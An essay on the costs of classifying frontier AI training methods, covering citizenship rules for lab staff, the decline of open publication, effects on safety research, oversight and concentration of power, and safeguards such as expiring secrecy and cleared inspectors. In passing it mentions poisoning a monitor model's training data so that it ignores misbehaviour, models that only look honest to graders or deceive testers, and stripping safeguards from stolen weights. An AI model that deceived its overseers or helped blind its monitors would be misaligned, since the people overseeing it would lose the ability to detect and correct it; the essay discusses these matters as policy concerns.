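No frontier lab publishes how many of its researchers are not US citizens, and the available statistics mostly measure something else. The estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated includes naturalized citizens and even Americans who studied abroad. Other studies use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38 percent of top AI researchers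 at American organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* puts researchers of Chinese and American origin together at 75 percent, which implies that about 37 percent were of American origin.

The share of immigrants can be even higher at the top of the field. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, all 11 researchers it named were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Immigrants had founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 American companies on a 2025 list of leading AI startups, according to Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025).

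Many of these people could hold a security clearance. Half of the defense industry's scientists and engineers with advanced degrees are foreign-born, according to a figure in the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024), so being born abroad does not keep people out of defense work. A citizenship rule would exclude those who have not naturalized, including permanent residents.

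In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers, 600 were born abroad and half of those have become citizens. A rule that only cleared citizens could work with secret training methods would remove the 300 noncitizens from that work on the first day, including some who had invented the methods. The lab could move them to other projects, but it would have to explain to the remaining 700 what they could no longer discuss with these colleagues. A permanent resident normally waits five years before applying for citizenship, and the clearance then takes most of a year, by which time the secret would probably have lost its value.

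The lab would also have a hard time replacing staff who are not citizens. More than half of doctorate holders working in computer science and mathematics in the United States are foreign-born, according to the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025). If every lab needed citizens at the same time, the labs would mostly be hiring from one another.

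Restrictions on foreign staff do respond to a real risk. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national with a green card, for allegedly planting a recording device in the company's headquarters (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*). Export rules would not have treated this employee as foreign, but a citizenship rule would have. Two weeks later, Casiano (2026), in *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*, reported that advocacy groups were calling foreign nationals at AI companies a national security threat. But someone without access to secrets can still plant a device if they can enter the building and colleagues talk freely there, so sweeping rooms for devices might have been more useful than screening researchers by citizenship.

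A lab can also judge employees by what they do. Just Security recommends the "technology control plans" that defense and semiconductor companies have used for decades, under which an employer decides who may see which controlled information and records what they do with it. Because an AI model can produce sensitive information on demand, a lab would have to log employees' prompts and the model's responses. Even with such a plan, some jobs would still require an export license for each foreign employee, and arms export rules include a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals.

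In April 2026, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign hires, according to Dwoskin and colleagues. Faster citizenship would reduce the damage from a citizenship rule, but it would also make citizenship weaker evidence of long attachment to the country, which the rule partly relies on.

### How much openness is left

Frontier labs have already given up much of the openness that a secrecy law could take away. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it published the model's size, design and training data mixture. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it disclosed none of these, citing competition and safety. A law against publishing its best training recipes would therefore mostly prohibit disclosures that OpenAI has already stopped making.

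Outside those labs, publication is still growing. Researchers submitted 21,575 papers to NeurIPS in 2025, 38 percent more than a year earlier, and the conference accepted 5,290. KrASIA reports that Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common author affiliation on accepted papers, followed by Google. So Google, a frontier developer, still publishes a great deal, although we cannot tell from a count of papers whether it includes its most valuable methods. I would guess that it mostly does not.

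Two other Chinese institutions ranked third and fourth. If the United States stopped its own researchers from publishing, American labs could still read Chinese papers, but Chinese work would make up a growing share of the research shared worldwide. Young researchers who want to build a reputation by publishing would have another reason to choose Beijing.

Universities would lose far more than closed labs would. Professors' careers and students' doctorates depend on publishing, and American universities train many foreigners who could not get security clearances. According to Xie and colleagues, people on temporary visas earned 46 percent of new science and engineering doctorates in the United States in 2020. A research group that worked on classified methods could rarely include these students.

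Developers of open-weight models cannot release the weights and hide the design, because anyone who runs a downloaded model needs code that describes how its parts fit together. If the government classified a new network design, no American company could release an open-weight model that used it. American startups that want models they can modify would then depend even more on Chinese models, which already lead among open-weight models.

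Patel and Han's measurements suggest that the public methods are also very valuable. American labs benefit from that work too, and they would lose some of it if researchers needed permission to publish. A law could avoid this by exempting universities and open-weight developers, but a method would then stay secret only until one of them rediscovered and published it.

### Safety research under secrecy

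Safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to detect when they do not. Much of this work involves training the strongest available model in new ways, observing how it responds, and looking for ways around its safeguards. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing secrets would hinder nearly every step. Fewer people could use the newest model. Each unusual experiment might need approval, and researchers studying a model's internal workings might be unable to export their data because it could reveal too much about the weights.

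Classifying algorithmic secrets would slow both capabilities and safety work. Safety might fall behind, because a lab under competitive pressure is likely to seek security clearances first for the people who build its next product. Outside researchers, who have no product to offer, would probably come last. They are useful because they did not build the system. A university group that knows how a lab trained its model can check whether the method teaches honesty or only teaches the model to look honest to its graders, and it can publish a fix that other labs can use.

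Classifying only the methods that raise capabilities would avoid some of these costs, but many of those methods, such as RLHF, also help make models safer. Safety tests can be commercial secrets too. Hattingh describes a company that invents a very efficient testing procedure, which competitors could copy if they knew its basic premise. The company might withhold the whole procedure, leaving outsiders unable to judge whether the test was any good.

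Supporters of secrecy reply that weak security is also dangerous, and that slower research is a small drawback compared with the benefit of protecting something that could cause extreme harm. If a careful lab learns how to build a very capable system and spends six months making it safe, a less careful rival that steals the method in the first month may finish first. The careful lab's safety work would then protect nobody from the rival's system. A thief who takes the model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

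This argument is strong for weights and for the few methods that would help someone build a weapon. It is weaker for general training methods, which a rival may find independently within months. The argument also holds only if the lab uses the time it gains for safety work, which no secrecy law proposed so far would require.

Security can also protect against sabotage, which secrecy alone does not do. Labs increasingly use one AI system to monitor another. An attacker who could not steal a model might still add corrupted examples to the monitor's training data so that it ignored certain kinds of misbehavior. Guarding against this requires checking what enters the lab's systems as well as what leaves. Clearances would help a little by making it harder to plant an employee. Classifying the monitoring method could hurt, because fewer people would be looking for the flaw.

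A sensible compromise would put the strictest controls on weights and the few most dangerous methods, and leave safety findings unrestricted by default. Secrecy would still conflict with openness about safety, because a convincing explanation of why a model is safe often depends on how the lab trained it.

### What outsiders could still learn

The public has no general right to know how a private company trains its models, so openness is already limited. Much of what outsiders know comes from safety reports, court cases, independent tests and employees who talk, and classification would weaken all of these sources.

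State lawmakers have tried to make safety reports compulsory. Hattingh examined four bills, from New York, California, Michigan and Illinois, as they stood in September 2025. The bills would have required frontier developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, but allowed them to redact trade secrets and anything that threatened national security. All but California's would have let the state attorney general request the unredacted version. The Michigan and Illinois bills would also have required a yearly outside audit, though the company would choose the auditor.

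Under such a law, journalists or officials can press a company to explain why it chose to black out a paragraph. If the paragraph were classified, the company could truthfully answer that disclosure was a crime. State officials without clearances could not check whether the secret was a dangerous method or an embarrassing test result. The federal classification order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can hardly show that they have done so without seeing the information.

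Secrecy can also become harder to undo over time. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products to protect public health. Hattingh explains that the court thought the companies could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had long allowed it. AI companies that had kept their methods secret for years on government orders could make a similar claim for compensation.

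Congress would learn more than the public, but secrecy would limit how it could use the information. Members can receive classified briefings, but only some of their staff can join them. A senator who heard that a lab had hidden a serious failure could question officials in private but could not tell voters why the law needed to change. In court, the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which may cause a lawsuit to fail.

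Employees would face the biggest change. A researcher who now tells a reporter that a lab is ignoring a dangerous result risks being fired or sued. If the result depended on a classified method, the researcher could also go to prison. Intelligence agency staff and contractors can lawfully report a classified concern to an inspector general and, through that office, to the congressional intelligence committees. A researcher at a private lab with no government contract may have no such office, so a secrecy law would have to create one and protect those who used it.

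Even a company can struggle to learn the government's reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the June letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. The White House also did not publish its voluntary framework for testing models. Neither case involved classified training methods, but both suggest that officials will not explain their decisions when the law does not require them to.

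### Power in fewer hands

In a fully compartmentalized lab, perhaps a dozen executives and officials would understand what the most capable system could do and how it worked. If they used it to spy on political opponents, or trained it to favor their own interests, most of the staff would not know enough to notice. Today an employee who dislikes what a lab is doing can quit and describe it in general terms to a competitor, a regulator or the press.

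Control over clearances would add to that power, because an official could end a researcher's career in the field by withdrawing their clearance. Courts have been very reluctant to second-guess such decisions since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). A judge found that the administration's treatment of Anthropic was illegal punishment for criticism, so it is reasonable to worry that officials would use clearances the same way.

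Secrecy might also benefit established labs. Gross points out that compulsory secrecy can favor incumbents, who keep profiting from past research while rivals lose the information they need to catch up. A startup that could not read the secret methods or afford a secure building would have little chance against three or four cleared companies. Those companies would have a commercial reason to ask for more secrecy, and officials would depend on their advice about what was dangerous.

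Supporters of a larger government role can fairly reply that a few unelected executives already control these systems. Bringing in officials who answer to a president, Congress and the courts could spread power more widely than leaving the labs alone, depending on who can check those officials.

### Safeguards that could limit the damage

The simplest safeguard is an expiry date. During World War II, any one of four agencies could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office would release it. Getting their agreement took two to six months, and reviewers tended to "play it safe" by leaving orders in place. In August 1945, officials gave the agencies 90 days to list the inventions that had to stay secret, after which the rest would be released. By the end of the year, fewer than 800 secrecy orders remained, most of them on nuclear energy.

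An AI law could work the same way from the start. A training method might stay classified for six months, roughly the length of a plausible lead, and then become unclassified unless an official explained in writing why rivals still lacked it. A method that helped people make weapons could have a longer term. To keep renewal from becoming a formality, a body other than the agency that wanted the secret should decide whether to grant it. The secrecy order on the radar-absorbing tile outlived its purpose even though it had to be renewed every year.

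Letting secrecy expire would not address dangers in the meantime, which is the argument for inspectors with security clearances. A small group of scientists, independent of both the lab and the agencies that use its models, could examine the training methods and repeat the safety tests. They would give Congress a full report and publish their conclusions without the technical details. METR's study of Anthropic, published with much of its evidence redacted, is a voluntary version of this.

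Readers of such a report have to trust the inspectors, so it matters who appoints them. Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by a developer would have the interest or expertise to challenge its claims of secrecy. Inspectors chosen by the NSA would have a similar problem if the NSA also wanted to use the models. Congress could appoint some inspectors and let them publish dissents. But if inspectors had to be citizens with clearances and a deep knowledge of frontier AI, many of the qualified people would already work for the labs they would be inspecting.

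Hattingh also proposes that companies should lose the right to withhold a trade secret when the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk, and that the state should be able to contest their redactions. Congress could adapt this for classified methods by requiring public summaries that describe any serious danger without revealing the methods. This seems possible for most dangers, since people can learn that a model sometimes deceives its testers, or that a lab failed to fix a known flaw, without learning how to train the model.
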